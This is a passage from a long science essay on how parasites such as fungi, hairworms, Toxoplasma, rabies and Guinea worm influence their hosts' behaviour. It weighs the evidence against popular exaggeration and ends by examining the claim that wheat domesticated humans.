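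The *Ophiocordyceps* fungi that infect carpenter ants are slower, taking weeks rather than days. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto it. After the ant dies, a stalk grows from behind its head and drops spores on the ants below. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* describes the heads of ants at the moment of biting. Fungal cells surrounded the brain but were not inside it. They also lay between the muscle fibres, and the jaw muscles had wasted away. Some ants seemed to live for up to six hours after biting. They ignored an ant of another species, which healthy ants on a trail would have attacked.

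Fredericksen and colleagues (2017) used electron microscopy and a deep-learning program to build a three-dimensional picture of the fungus in an ant's body. They found fungal cells inside muscle fibres, which the earlier work had not. The cells had also joined into networks around the muscles, but again there were none in the brain. *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, a 2021 review, also reports that *Ophiocordyceps* enters nervous tissue only after the ant is dead, whereas *Entomophthora* and its relatives enter the brains of living insects. The ant's brain may still be involved, because the fungus can release chemicals that reach it from outside.

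The place where the ant bites also varies more than popular accounts suggest. *Metabarcoding reveals a hidden endophytic stage of the 'zombie-ant' fungus*, published in July 2026, reports infected ants attached to mosses, leaves and bromeliads in a Brazilian forest reserve.

*Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen* reports that precise manipulation of insects has arisen several times among fungi, which is good evidence that it meets Poulin's criterion of repeated evolution. Some viruses and flukes also make insects climb.

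### Hairworms that need water

Adult hairworms live and mate in water, but they grow up inside land insects such as crickets and mantids. A mature worm therefore has to get its host to a stream or pool. *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* (Thomas et al., 2002) found that infected crickets were more likely than healthy ones to jump into water, but found no evidence that they detected water from a distance. The insects seemed to wander erratically until they came close to water, at which point a second change in behaviour made them enter it.

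Light may help guide infected crickets. Ponton and colleagues (2011) found in *Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation* that infected crickets responded to light in a directed way that healthy ones did not. The crickets mostly returned to normal after the worm had left, and a cricket can live for months afterwards. This recovery is evidence that the worm's presence maintains the behaviour.

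Mantids infected with hairworms seem to be drawn to water by horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side. Water reflects a lot of this light, and so does asphalt. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (Sawada et al., 2024) reports that infected mantids also walk onto asphalt roads, where hairworms cannot breed.

How the worm causes these changes is much less certain. In *Massive horizontal gene transfer and the evolution of nematomorph-driven behavioral manipulation of mantids*, Mishina and colleagues (2023) proposed that one hairworm had acquired more than 1,400 genes from mantids and used some of them to influence its host. Horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between species by means other than inheritance, is common in bacteria, but a transfer of this size between animals would be extraordinary. Because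 the worms had grown inside mantids, traces of mantid tissue in the samples could produce similar results. Finding the genes in the worm's own chromosomes, next to DNA that clearly belongs to the worm, would be much stronger evidence. Without that, gene transfer is best treated as unconfirmed, though the evidence that infected insects enter water doesn't depend on it.

### Exaggeration

The parasitologist Jean-François Doherty argued in *When fiction becomes fact* (2020) that scientists as well as journalists exaggerate host manipulation. Science-fiction metaphors and language that attributes human purposes to parasites had become more common over the previous two decades. He thought repeating them could distort how researchers understand host manipulation.

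Experiments show that a stung cockroach loses most of its drive to walk, but Gal and Libersat write that the wasp hijacks the cockroach's "free will", and a 2018 review that covers the same wasp is titled *Mind Control*. Calling the ant a "zombie" is similarly misleading if it suggests that a fungus has moved into the ant's brain and taken over its decisions.

Exaggeration can also affect which results people trust. Lafferty and Morris had asked for further work to confirm the killifish study, but Weinersmith and colleagues report that other publications had cited it more than 635 times by 2023. They add that only about 10 per cent of recent studies of worms that pass from prey to predator used experimental infections. In the rest, it is hard to rule out that odd behaviour led to infection rather than the reverse.

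None of this disproves that parasites manipulate their hosts, but anyone who cites them as examples of control should rely on the measured effect, which is usually narrower than the word "control" suggests.

### How precision arises without intelligence

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins explained how an organism without a brain could evolve precise effects on one with a brain. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as eye colour. Dawkins argued that the effects of an organism's genes can extend beyond its body. Genes that affect how a beaver builds its dam also affect the size of the lake behind it, and selection can favour them for that reason. In the same way, selection can favour a parasite's genes for their effects on a host's behaviour.

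Moth caterpillars infected with a certain virus normally climb before they die. Elya and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which disrupting a single viral gene, *egt*, prevented the climbing. The gene inactivates a hormone involved in moulting. Some other viruses cause climbing without needing this gene, so there must be more than one way to produce the effect.

A parasite also doesn't have to supply the whole behaviour. A healthy fly can already walk, keep its balance and become more active at certain times of day. If a fungal chemical sets off neurons that increase activity, the fly's own nervous system coordinates its legs, so the fungus doesn't need instructions for walking.

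Elya and colleagues suggest that parasites may more easily evolve to affect general activity than to affect the specific neurons for climbing. Acting on body clocks would be a useful way to do this, because all flies have them and the fungus infects many species. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, a 2025 review, extends this idea to other parasites, which might affect the clock by invading the brain or releasing chemicals. For most of these parasites, the idea is still a proposal.

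### Arms races and rare enemies

Hosts evolve too. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described the result as an arms race, in which an improvement on one side favours a counter-improvement on the other. *Gammarus pulex*, a small freshwater crustacean, shows signs of this. A certain parasitic worm changes how it responds to light, and Weinersmith and colleagues report that crustaceans from places without the worm are more susceptible to this change than those from places with it. Those that live alongside the worm have probably evolved some resistance.

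The two sides of an arms race often face unequal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs noted that a rabbit runs for its life while a fox runs only for its dinner. Hairworms face more pressure than the crickets they infect. A worm that never reaches water leaves no offspring, so every living hairworm descends entirely from worms that reached water. But most crickets may come from ancestors that never carried a worm. Dawkins called this the rare-enemy effect, in which selection for a defence is weak if few hosts ever meet the enemy.

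Suppose that one host in 1,000 carries a parasite that stops it reproducing. If an uninfected host has a fitness of 1, hosts without a defence have an average fitness of 0.999. Now suppose that a mutation gives complete protection but reduces fitness by 0.5 per cent, perhaps because the defence uses energy. Every host with the mutation then has a fitness of 0.995, whether or not it would have met the parasite. The mutation does not spread, because 0.995 is lower than the average fitness of hosts without it.

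If the two types start equally common, there will be about 67 defended hosts for every 100 undefended ones after 100 generations, and about 13 after 500.

More generally, a defence that always works will spread if

c < p × L

where c is its cost, p is the proportion of hosts that would become infected without it, and L is the proportion of reproduction that an infected host loses. In the example, L is 1 and c is 0.005, so more than one host in 200 would have to be at risk before the defence paid for itself. If the defence worked only half the time, the threshold would be about one in 100.

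The rare-enemy effect therefore allows a weak or slow-evolving parasite to keep manipulating its host, but only while it stays rare or does little harm. If the parasite becomes common, defences that used to do the host more harm than good become worthwhile. Where manipulation has lasted for millions of years, this may be more because hosts seldom meet the parasite than because resisting it would be hard.

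This explanation does not work for killifish. In marshes where the fluke lives, it often infects every adult fish, sometimes with more than 1,000 cysts. An effective defence that did the fish little harm ought to spread under those conditions. Either no such defence has arisen, or the available ones do more harm than good.

### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to these cases.

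| Case | Target | Range | Correction | Resistance by the host | Can the host end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluke in killifish | Probably being eaten by a bird | A few conspicuous movements | None shown | Many infected fish survive | No known way |
| Jewel wasp and cockroach | A live food supply in the nest | Walking, escape and location | Yes, while the wasp stings and leads | Possible before the head sting, slight afterwards | Rarely, once the venom acts |
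| Fungus in flies | A death position that spreads spores | Walking and a final posture | None shown | None observed | No |
| Fungus in ants | A firm grip on a plant | Leaving the nest, climbing and biting | None shown | None observed after the bite | No |
| Hairworm in crickets and mantids | Entry into water | Wandering, response to light and entering water | None shown | Little studied | No, but crickets mostly recover when the worm leaves |

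All five parasites plausibly have a target, but natural selection fixed it, so a fungus cannot decide that a particular ant should stay in its nest and recruit others. The target may also be imprecise. Jacquin, Mori and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*, note that manipulated hosts can become easy prey for the wrong predators, in which the parasite dies.

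Only the wasp clearly corrects herself when she is off target. She searches for the ganglion with her stinger, and she holds the cockroach by its antenna, so she can pull it back if it veers away from the nest. This is control, although of little more than whether the cockroach walks and where it goes.

The fungi and hairworms strongly influence one or two of their hosts' acts, but it is harder to show that they correct a host that goes off course. If someone knocked a dying fly off its stem and it climbed again, that might only be because the same chemical was still in its blood. The mantids on asphalt suggest that the hairworm doesn't check whether the shiny surface is wet. On present evidence, these parasites are more like switches than controllers in Dennett's sense.

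A cockroach has the best chance of resisting a wasp early in the attack. Kenneth Catania filmed wasp attacks for *How Not to Be Turned into a Zombie* (2018) and found that cockroaches could often avoid the head sting by kicking the wasp. Once the venom takes effect, the cockroach can no longer run away, which is its most obvious defence.

These hosts also have little ability to work out what is happening to them. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, compared with the frog's 15 million. A fly cannot look for a treatment or learn from other flies' deaths to avoid spores. A fungus has no neurons, so the gap between fungus and fly is between no intelligence and very little. The wasp and the cockroach are close in intelligence, since both are insects with complex behaviour.

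The killifish is probably the most intelligent of the five hosts, and the fluke controls it less than the other parasites control their hosts. The fluke makes certain movements more frequent and sharply raises the chance that a bird will eat the fish, but it does not determine when the fish surfaces or where it swims.

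## Parasites in mammals and humans

A parasite that steers a mammal has to affect a far larger brain than an insect's. A rat has about 200 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Biologists know of few convincing cases of manipulation in mammals. In *Who makes the decisions?* (2025), the parasitologist Joanne Webster recalls that rabies was the notable exception when she began to study *Toxoplasma gondii* in rats in the 1990s. *Toxoplasma* is now the most famous case, and it also infects people.

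### Rats that stop avoiding cats

*Toxoplasma* can infect any warm-blooded animal, but it reproduces sexually only in the guts of cats, domestic or wild. Infected cats shed tough, egg-like oocysts in their faeces, and other animals swallow them with food, soil or water. In its new host, the parasite multiplies quickly and spreads through the body. It then slows down and forms cysts, mainly in nerve and muscle cells, which can last for the rest of the host's life. If a cat eats the host, the cycle starts again.

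Vyas (2015) points out in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* that reaching a cat allows the parasite to mix its genes with those of others and to spread to plant-eating animals, which cannot catch it by eating infected prey. But it can persist for some time without cats. Webster tested rats in an outdoor enclosure that had kept cats out for about three years, and 35 per cent had antibodies to the parasite, the same proportion as among wild rats nearby. Mothers had probably passed it to their young. The parasite is therefore likely to be under weaker selection to get rats eaten than a hairworm is to get its host into water, since the hairworm cannot reproduce otherwise.

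*Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, 2000) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers put each rat in a pen two metres square with a different smell in each corner: the rat's own, fresh wood chips, cat urine and rabbit urine. They filmed the rats for ten hours a night, moved the smells between tests and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats had the parasite. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the corner with cat urine, but infected rats did not, and some preferred it.

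In *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific* (2007), Vyas, Kim and colleagues measured the size of this change in laboratory animals. They put bobcat urine in one quarter of a circular arena and rabbit urine in the opposite quarter, then scored each rat by dividing its time in the bobcat quarter by its total time in both quarters. A rat with no preference would score 0.5. Ten uninfected rats averaged 0.35 and ten infected ones 0.61, which Vyas and colleagues call a mild attraction. In mice, infection raised the average from 0.14 to 0.44, so the infected mice lost most of their aversion but still did not prefer the bobcat's smell.

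In another test, which popular accounts rarely mention, the researchers used a towel and collar that smelled strongly of cat. Infected and uninfected rats both stayed away almost entirely, scoring 0.08 and 0.06. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a strong enough signal of danger can still drive an infected rat away.

### Fear of cats or fear in general

If infected rats lost only their fear of cats, that would look like an adaptation, while a general loss of caution could be a side effect of brain disease. Vyas and colleagues found a specific change. Infected rats learned to fear a tone paired with an electric shock, froze as much as uninfected rats when they heard it again, and were just as wary of the middle of an open arena. Webster adds that infected wild rats kept their social rank and mated as often as uninfected ones. She also cites experiments in which infection did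 not change rats' responses to the smell of dogs, mink or foxes.

*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite in mice. Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and readily investigated an experimenter's hand, which uninfected mice avoided or tried to bury. When bobcat urine was the only smell available, infected mice were attracted to it. But when they could also choose fox urine, guinea pig urine or their own smell, they explored the fox and guinea pig areas more than uninfected mice did and showed no special interest in the bobcat urine. They also spent more time near an anaesthetised rat, although the parasite cannot reproduce sexually inside a rat that eats an infected mouse.

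The changes were larger in mice with more cysts, which tended to have more brain inflammation. Parasite strains that left few cysts had little effect. Boillat and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to the immune response rather than to an attack on the brain circuits for fearing cats.

An earlier experiment complicates this explanation. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) infected groups of ten male mice with one of two milder strains and tested them after three weeks, two months and four months. Both groups showed no aversion to bobcat urine in any of the tests. After the last test, the researchers could detect neither parasites nor continuing inflammation in the brains of mice infected with one of the strains. Brief inflammation early in the infection might have caused lasting damage,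 so both results could be right. But if the parasites had gone, they could not have been maintaining the behaviour, let alone correcting it. Ingram and colleagues compared bobcat urine only with rabbit urine, so they could not tell whether the mice had lost their fear of cats or of predators generally.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of animal. Mice often become seriously ill from *Toxoplasma*, while rats usually stay healthy. Webster and her co-workers argue that rats are therefore better for detecting subtle manipulation. But results conflict even among mice. The review *Beyond Latency* describes infected male mice that explored a newly opened part of a maze less than healthy ones, whereas the infected mice that Boillat and colleagues studied explored more.

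There is also some evidence of a chemical mechanism. *Toxoplasma* has genes for an enzyme that helps make dopamine, a brain chemical involved in movement and motivation. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) compared 61 rats infected with ordinary or genetically altered parasites with 24 uninfected rats. Among rats with altered parasites, those whose parasites made more of the enzyme tended to spend more time in the cat's area. But ordinary parasites had the largest effect, so the enzyme cannot be the whole explanation. However, the genetic changes may also have weakened the altered strains. Two earlier studies of mice found no link between the enzyme and behaviour.

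Infected rats' attraction to the smell of cats may involve sexual circuits. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) found that the smell activated brain pathways that normally respond to potential mates.

The evidence is weakest for Poulin's fitness criterion. Webster's team considered it unethical to let cats hunt the rats and used urine instead, so these experiments don't show how many more infected than uninfected rats a cat would catch. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* (2011) mentions two pieces of indirect evidence: infected rats are easier to trap, and predators catch rodents with certain related parasites more often. *Toxoplasma* probably reduces rodents' avoidance of cats, but it is less certain that selection favoured it for that effect, especially in mice.

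### Chimpanzees, hyenas and wolves

Researchers can choose at random which laboratory rats to infect, but with larger mammals they usually have to compare animals that caught the parasite naturally with uninfected ones. If the infected animals are bolder, their boldness may have led to the infection rather than the reverse.

*Morbid attraction to leopard urine in Toxoplasma-infected chimpanzees* (Poirotte, Kappeler and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 33 chimpanzees at a research centre in Gabon, nine of which were infected with Toxoplasma. When the researchers put leopard urine on the enclosure fences, the infected chimpanzees investigated it more often than the others did. The two groups did not clearly differ in their response to lion or tiger urine. Poirotte and colleagues suggest that the parasite might have adapted to a primate that leopards hunt.

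In *Does a Brain Parasite Make Chimps Morbidly Attracted to Leopards?* (2016), the science writer Ed Yong doubted the result because of this specificity. The parasite changes how rodents respond to many kinds of cat, so if it changed chimpanzees' response only to leopards, it would have to affect each host differently. Only nine of the animals were infected, so the result could also be due to chance. According to an article in The Wire, leopards may not be important predators of chimpanzees. In one forest, only one in 200 leopard droppings contained chimpanzee remains, and lions have killed chimpanzees in Tanzania. Poirotte told The New York Times (2016) that testing chimpanzees before and after infection might show whether the parasite caused the difference, but this experiment would be very hard to arrange.

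Gering and colleagues (2021) had better evidence of harm, from three decades of observations of wild spotted hyenas in Kenya. Infected cubs went about twice as close to lions as uninfected cubs, and lions killed a larger share of them. The difference in distance disappeared in older hyenas. Bold cubs may instead be more likely to become infected, and Gering and colleagues leave open whether the parasite evolved to affect hyenas in this way. Lions often don't eat the hyenas they kill, in which case the parasite dies with its host.

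Meyer and colleagues (2022) analysed 26 years of records on more than 200 grey wolves in Yellowstone National Park and found that wolves whose territories overlapped with areas of many cougars were more likely to carry *Toxoplasma*. Infected wolves were about 11 times as likely to leave their packs and about 46 times as likely to become pack leaders. Estimates this large from so few animals are imprecise, and wolves that roam or lead may be more exposed to the parasite. Pack leaders can usually breed, so if the infection does cause the behaviour, it may lead some wolves to have more offspring, even though the parasite is supposed to make its host more likely to be eaten.

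In other hosts, *Toxoplasma* has effects that cannot help it reach a cat. Webster reports that sea otters with moderate to severe brain inflammation from the parasite were 3.7 times as likely as uninfected otters to suffer shark attacks. Sharks are no use to the parasite, so this is a side effect, and similar changes in other large mammals may be too.

### Toxoplasma in people

Calvo-Urbano and colleagues cite an average Toxoplasma infection rate of about 26 per cent among humans worldwide. Big cats rarely eat people now, so changing human behaviour would hardly ever help the parasite reach a cat. Any change would have to be a side effect or, as Poirotte and colleagues propose, a legacy of the time when cats regularly hunted human ancestors.

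The Czech parasitologist Jaroslav Flegr has looked for such changes since the 1990s. In one of his studies, infected people had 2.65 times the odds of a traffic accident. In *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, his group reported that infected men rated the smell of cat urine as more pleasant than uninfected men did, while infected women rated it as less pleasant. Differences between the sexes are common in this research. The review *Toxoplasma gondii and suicidal behaviour* describes a study of 1,000 healthy adults in which infection was associated with higher aggression scores in women and with more impulsive sensation-seeking in men aged 60 or under. These differences may be real, but testing several traits in each sex and age group also makes chance findings more likely.

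Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that, among nearly 1,500 American students, those with antibodies to *Toxoplasma gondii* were 1.4 times as likely as those without to be studying business. Among 197 people at events for entrepreneurs, those with antibodies were 1.8 times as likely to have started a company. The researchers suggested that infection might reduce the fear of failure, but they did not know whether people had caught the parasite before or after choosing a career. According to *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, another study used economic games to measure women's financial risk-taking and found no significant link with infection.

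Sugden and colleagues (2016) used a less selective sample, from a study that has followed people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They tested 837 of them at age 38, and 28 per cent had antibodies. Infection had little or no relation to psychiatric disorders, impulse control, personality or mental performance. The researchers could have missed a small effect, but they should have found effects as large as those in some popular accounts. In a 2020 review, Johnson and Koshy asked how much of the research on rodents and humans is real and how much is media hype. They found the human evidence mixed.

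Two studies published in 2026 are much larger, but their results differ. Israel, Merzon and colleagues (2026), in *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults*, matched 19,443 infected members of an Israeli health service with the same number of uninfected members. About 97 per cent were women, mostly because the service tests for the parasite around pregnancy. Over an average of nearly 13 years, the infected group's rate was 22 per cent higher for motor accidents, 27 per cent higher for work accidents and 82 per cent higher for suicide attempts.

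Infected people also had higher rates of syphilis, hepatitis C, caesarean births and back pain. Recklessness might explain some of these, but hardly all. The researchers matched people for age, sex, ethnic group and social position, among other things, but not for smoking or drinking, and they did not know when anyone had caught the parasite. Unmeasured differences in how people lived could therefore explain much of the pattern. Even if the parasite caused all the extra motor accidents, its effect would be much smaller than Flegr reported.

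Pang, Valente and colleagues (2026), in *Does Toxoplasma gondii infection have a causal impact on human psychopathology?*, tried to avoid this problem by using Mendelian randomisation, which compares people with different inherited gene variants. People inherit these variants by chance at conception, so reckless behaviour can't affect who has them. They chose variants associated with having antibodies to *Toxoplasma*, or with having more of them. If the infection caused schizophrenia or risk-taking, these should have been more common in people with those variants, but they were not.

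The method is limited because genes are only a rough guide to infection, which depends heavily on exposure through food and soil. Pang and colleagues also could not rule out small effects, or effects that occur only at a certain stage of infection. But their result makes it less likely that *Toxoplasma* is a major cause of human risk-taking. At most, the parasite seems to influence people slightly, without benefiting from it.

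### Rabies

Rabies changes an animal's behaviour in a way that directly spreads the parasite. The virus usually enters through a bite, travels along the nerves to the brain and later reaches the salivary glands. A dog with the furious form of the disease wanders about and bites without provocation. It also has trouble swallowing, so infectious saliva collects in its mouth. Together, these symptoms look well designed for spreading a virus through bites.

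Brain disease could still produce some of these effects by accident, and many infected dogs become paralysed rather than aggressive. Hueffer and colleagues (2017) found a more direct mechanism. A small part of the virus's surface protein blocks receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. Mice became more active after the researchers injected this fragment into their brains. The experiment shows that part of the virus can change behaviour without an infection, although moving more is very different from biting.

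People with rabies can become agitated and have painful throat spasms when they try to drink, but they almost never infect anyone by biting. Like *Toxoplasma*, the virus can severely affect humans without their behavior helping it spread.

Human intelligence helps against rabies mainly before symptoms appear, because the disease almost always kills after that. In 1885, Louis Pasteur gave an experimental vaccine to a boy bitten by a rabid dog, and the boy survived. Modern vaccines, given promptly and with antibodies for severe bites, prevent nearly every case. The virus normally takes weeks or months to reach the brain, which leaves time for the immune system to respond.

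Vaccinating dogs stops the virus before it reaches people. If each rabid dog would infect R others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks once the proportion of immune dogs exceeds

1 − 1/R

Hampson and colleagues (2009) estimated that R for dog rabies, the average number of dogs that one rabid dog infects in an unvaccinated population, lies between 1 and 2. If R is 1.5, making one dog in three immune would be enough to keep an outbreak from growing. Campaigns aim to vaccinate 70 per cent of dogs because vaccinated dogs die and unvaccinated puppies replace them.

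The World Health Organization still estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, mostly through dog bites in Asia and Africa. But in the Americas, human cases caught from dogs have fallen by about 98 per cent since the early 1980s, and in 2019 Mexico became the first country the WHO recognised as having eliminated human deaths from dog-transmitted rabies. The remaining deaths are due more to a lack of money and organisation than to any new defence in the virus.

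### Guinea worm

Unlike *Toxoplasma* and rabies, the Guinea worm depends on human behaviour for much of its life cycle. People swallow its larvae when they drink water containing tiny infected crustaceans. About a year later, a female worm up to a metre long moves towards the skin, usually on a leg or foot, and causes a burning blister. Many people put the limb in water to relieve the pain. The blister bursts, and the worm releases hundreds of thousands of larvae, which other crustaceans eat.

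Pain is enough to make a person cool the burn, which is a sensible response, so the worm does not need to alter the brain's decision-making. It is hard to prove that the burning evolved for this purpose, since a large worm breaking through skin might hurt anyway. But the behaviour clearly helps the worm, and the burning prompts it at exactly the right time.

People who understand the cycle can relieve the pain without helping the worm. They can soak the blister in a bucket, which brings the same relief as a pond, and pour the water onto dry ground, where the larvae die. The Russian naturalist Alexei Fedchenko identified the role of the crustaceans around 1870. More than a century later, health workers used that knowledge in an eradication campaign, without a vaccine or a drug that cures the disease. They gave people cloth filters for drinking water, treated ponds to kill the crustaceans and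 persuaded people with blisters to stay out of the water.

In 1986, an estimated 3.5 million people caught Guinea worm disease. The official count was 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The last cases are hard to eliminate partly because the worm also infects dogs and other animals, with several hundred animal infections a year recently. Health workers now tether infected dogs and encourage people to bury fish waste, which dogs might otherwise eat. The campaign has had to add responses when it discovered new routes of infection, as Ashby's law would predict, while the worm still depends on reaching water.

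### Coronaviruses

In spring 2020, governments told about half the world's population to stay at home because of Covid. Withers's example in the Guardian seems persuasive because few organisms have changed human behaviour so much so quickly.

But most of this change was bad for the virus. Covid spreads when people meet, and lockdowns kept them apart. In Dahl's terms the virus had negative power, like the father whose son responded to requests to mow the lawn by going swimming. People chose lockdowns as a defence, though not always wisely, and selection did not produce them as a way of spreading viruses.

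The Covid virus benefited more from people who did not change their behaviour, because someone who is infected can pass it on before feeling ill, while still going to work and seeing friends. The coronavirus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 spread mainly after symptoms began, so health workers could find and isolate most infectious people, and they ended the outbreak after about 8,100 known cases. The same methods slowed Covid but did not end it, and people now live with it, helped by vaccines. Human control over coronaviruses is therefore limited, but this does not mean the viruses control people.

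### Whether brains evolved defences

Manipulation might be rare in mammals because their brains have evolved to resist it. In *Invisible Designers* (2019), the psychologist Marco Del Giudice proposed that parasites have helped to shape how nervous systems work. He described four kinds of defence:

- keeping parasites and their chemicals out of the brain
- making manipulation more costly for the parasite
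- using more complex signals, which are harder to imitate
- making the brain robust, so that interference with one part does less damage

The body releases many hormones in pulses, so a parasite that released one steadily would produce the wrong signal. To imitate the right signal, it would have to match the timing as well as the chemical.

A general defence against parasites could evolve despite the rare-enemy effect, in which a rare parasite selects only weakly for resistance to it. Suppose that 20 species of parasite each infect one host in 1,000, that no host has more than one, and that infected hosts never reproduce. Together the parasites infect one host in 50. A defence that worked against all of them would spread if it reduced fitness by less than 2 per cent, whereas the limit for a defence against just one would be 0.1 per cent.

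The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. The blood–brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain, obstructs parasites. But it also protects the brain from toxins and keeps its chemistry stable, so it might have evolved without manipulative parasites. Complex signals and spare pathways also have uses besides defence. Resistance in the crustacean *Gammarus* suggests that hosts can evolve defences against manipulation, but it does not show that such defences shaped the brains of mammals. A stronger test would check whether, among related species, those historically more exposed to manipulative parasites have better defences.

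The shortage of mammalian cases fits Del Giudice's hypothesis but has other possible explanations. One is relative size, since a fungus can fill much of a fly's body, while a *Toxoplasma* cyst is tiny compared with a rat. Another is that researchers can infect thousands of flies and watch them die, but cannot do this with chimpanzees. The hypothesis is plausible but largely untested.

### How much control these parasites have

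Applied to these cases, the five questions give the following answers.

| Case | Target | Range | Correction | Resistance | Can the host end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxoplasma* in rodents | Possibly being eaten by a cat | Caution, perhaps only towards cats | None shown | A strong smell of cat still repelled infected rats | No known way |
| *Toxoplasma* in people | None that helps the parasite today | Small effects at most, still unproven | None shown | Most infected people live normally | People can avoid infection, but no drug clears the cysts |
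| Rabies in dogs | Biting while the saliva is infectious | Wandering and aggression | None shown | Little or none after symptoms begin | A dog cannot, but people can vaccinate it |
| Guinea worm in people | Putting the blister in water | One action | Pain continues until something relieves it | Strong once people understand the cycle | Nearly, through the eradication campaign |
| Coronaviruses in people | None for the changes in social behaviour | Very wide | None | People isolate and vaccinate | They ended SARS but not Covid |

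Guinea worm comes closest to correcting its host, since a person who stays out of water remains in pain. But a bucket of water relieves the pain as well as a pond does. The worm still has much less control over its host than the jewel wasp, which can pull a cockroach back towards the nest.

These parasites also do not combine broad effects with a specific target. Coronaviruses affected almost every part of human life without steering people towards a particular outcome. Guinea worm plausibly does steer people towards one, but it affects only a single action. None of these parasites can give a person a new goal.

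A larger brain does not reliably protect an individual. A person with advanced rabies can resist it no better than a dog can. People have an advantage over other hosts because they can learn from earlier victims and act before they are infected. A villager can avoid Guinea worm by filtering pond water, without having had the disease or knowing who discovered how it spreads.

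## Whether wheat domesticated humans

People have learned to avoid or contain several parasites, but few want to avoid wheat, because billions of people live on it. Farmers plough, sow and weed for it every year. Domestication is a lasting relationship in which one species manages the reproduction and care of another, and both change as a result. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, from which Jesse Stone took his example, argues that wheat domesticated humans, whereas most people assume that humans manage wheat.

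### Harari's argument

Harari begins with wheat's success, in a passage that the blog post *The Invention of Farming* quotes. Ten thousand years ago wheat was one of many wild grasses and grew only in a small part of the Middle East. It now covers about 870,000 square miles (2.25 million square kilometres), almost ten times the area of Britain.

Harari's next premise is that wheat's success required hard human labour. He says foragers had lived fairly comfortably, while farmers had to clear stones, pull weeds, carry water, guard the crop against rabbits and locusts, and spread dung on the soil. He adds that the average farmer ate worse than the average forager, and that ancient skeletons show slipped discs, arthritis and hernias. The work also took so much time that people had to settle permanently beside their fields. He concludes that wheat "domesticated us", pointing out that the word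 comes from the Latin for "house" and that humans are the ones who live in houses.

The point about houses proves little, since a shepherd may sleep in a hut while his sheep stay in the field, and nobody concludes that the sheep keep the shepherd. The other premises, if true, show that wheat steered people, in the sense that it gained from a lasting change in their behaviour. Whether this is also control, or domestication, depends on what wheat can do when people behave differently.

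The first premise is true, although "wheat" covers several species, and the ones that spread across the world were those that people sowed. Wild einkorn and wild emmer, the ancestors of the first cultivated wheats, still grow in the Middle East but never spread worldwide. Bread wheat, which makes up most of today's crop, has no wild form. It arose when cultivated emmer crossed with a wild goat grass, probably in or near farmers' fields.

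### Earlier and later versions

The idea that plants domesticated humans predates Harari. In *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), the archaeologist David Rindos explained farming as coevolution, in which two species each affect the other's evolution. Salon's *Did humans domesticate plants, or did they domesticate us?* quotes his view that agriculture is "a type of animal-plant relationship". People who ate a plant also scattered and protected it, and the variants that did best under this treatment became more common, even if nobody planned it. According to *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Rindos asked whether humans had domesticated the grass or the grass had domesticated humans. He answered that we "might equally well" say that the plants chose humans to protect them. Rindos saw these as two descriptions of one process, so the second gives no more reason than the first to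 think either species was in charge.

Stephen Budiansky's *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) applied a similar idea to animals, arguing that some species did better living alongside people than staying wild. In *The Botany of Desire* (2001), the journalist Michael Pollan compared a gardener with a bee. A bee that seems to be exploiting an apple blossom also carries the tree's pollen. Plants that satisfied people's desires likewise got people to spread them. Pollan did not think the plants intended this.

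The historian Jonathan Markley took the reversal furthest in *A child said, 'What is the grass?'*, which tells the history of the world from the side of the grasses, with humans as their domestic animals. He said science fiction had helped him step outside the human point of view. The exercise is enjoyable, but much of its force comes from verbs that assume the conclusion, as when the grasses are "waiting" for an opportunity and put primates to work.

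Two later writers explained human dependence without attributing a plan to the plant. In *Entangled* (2012), the archaeologist Ian Hodder described how people come to depend on things that then need their care. At Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in Turkey, people built mud-brick houses and had to prop and replaster the walls when they sagged. This work kept residents busy for centuries, even though the walls were not in control. James C. Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that cereals tied farmers to a yearly calendar and made them easy to tax. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, and officials can measure it, store it and cart it away.

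The archaeobotanist Robert Spengler published *Nature's Greatest Success: How Plants Evolved to Exploit Humanity* in 2025. New Books Network's *Robert N. Spengler, "Nature's Greatest Success"* describes humanity in the book as the grasses' "unwitting labor force". The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Upcoming Book Nature's Greatest Success Presents New Paradigm of Domestication* (2025) describes a less dramatic argument, in which domestication emerged from evolution after human activity removed some of the ecological pressures on plants. If so, early farmers did not design wheat, but that doesn't mean wheat directed them.

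### Whether farming meant more work

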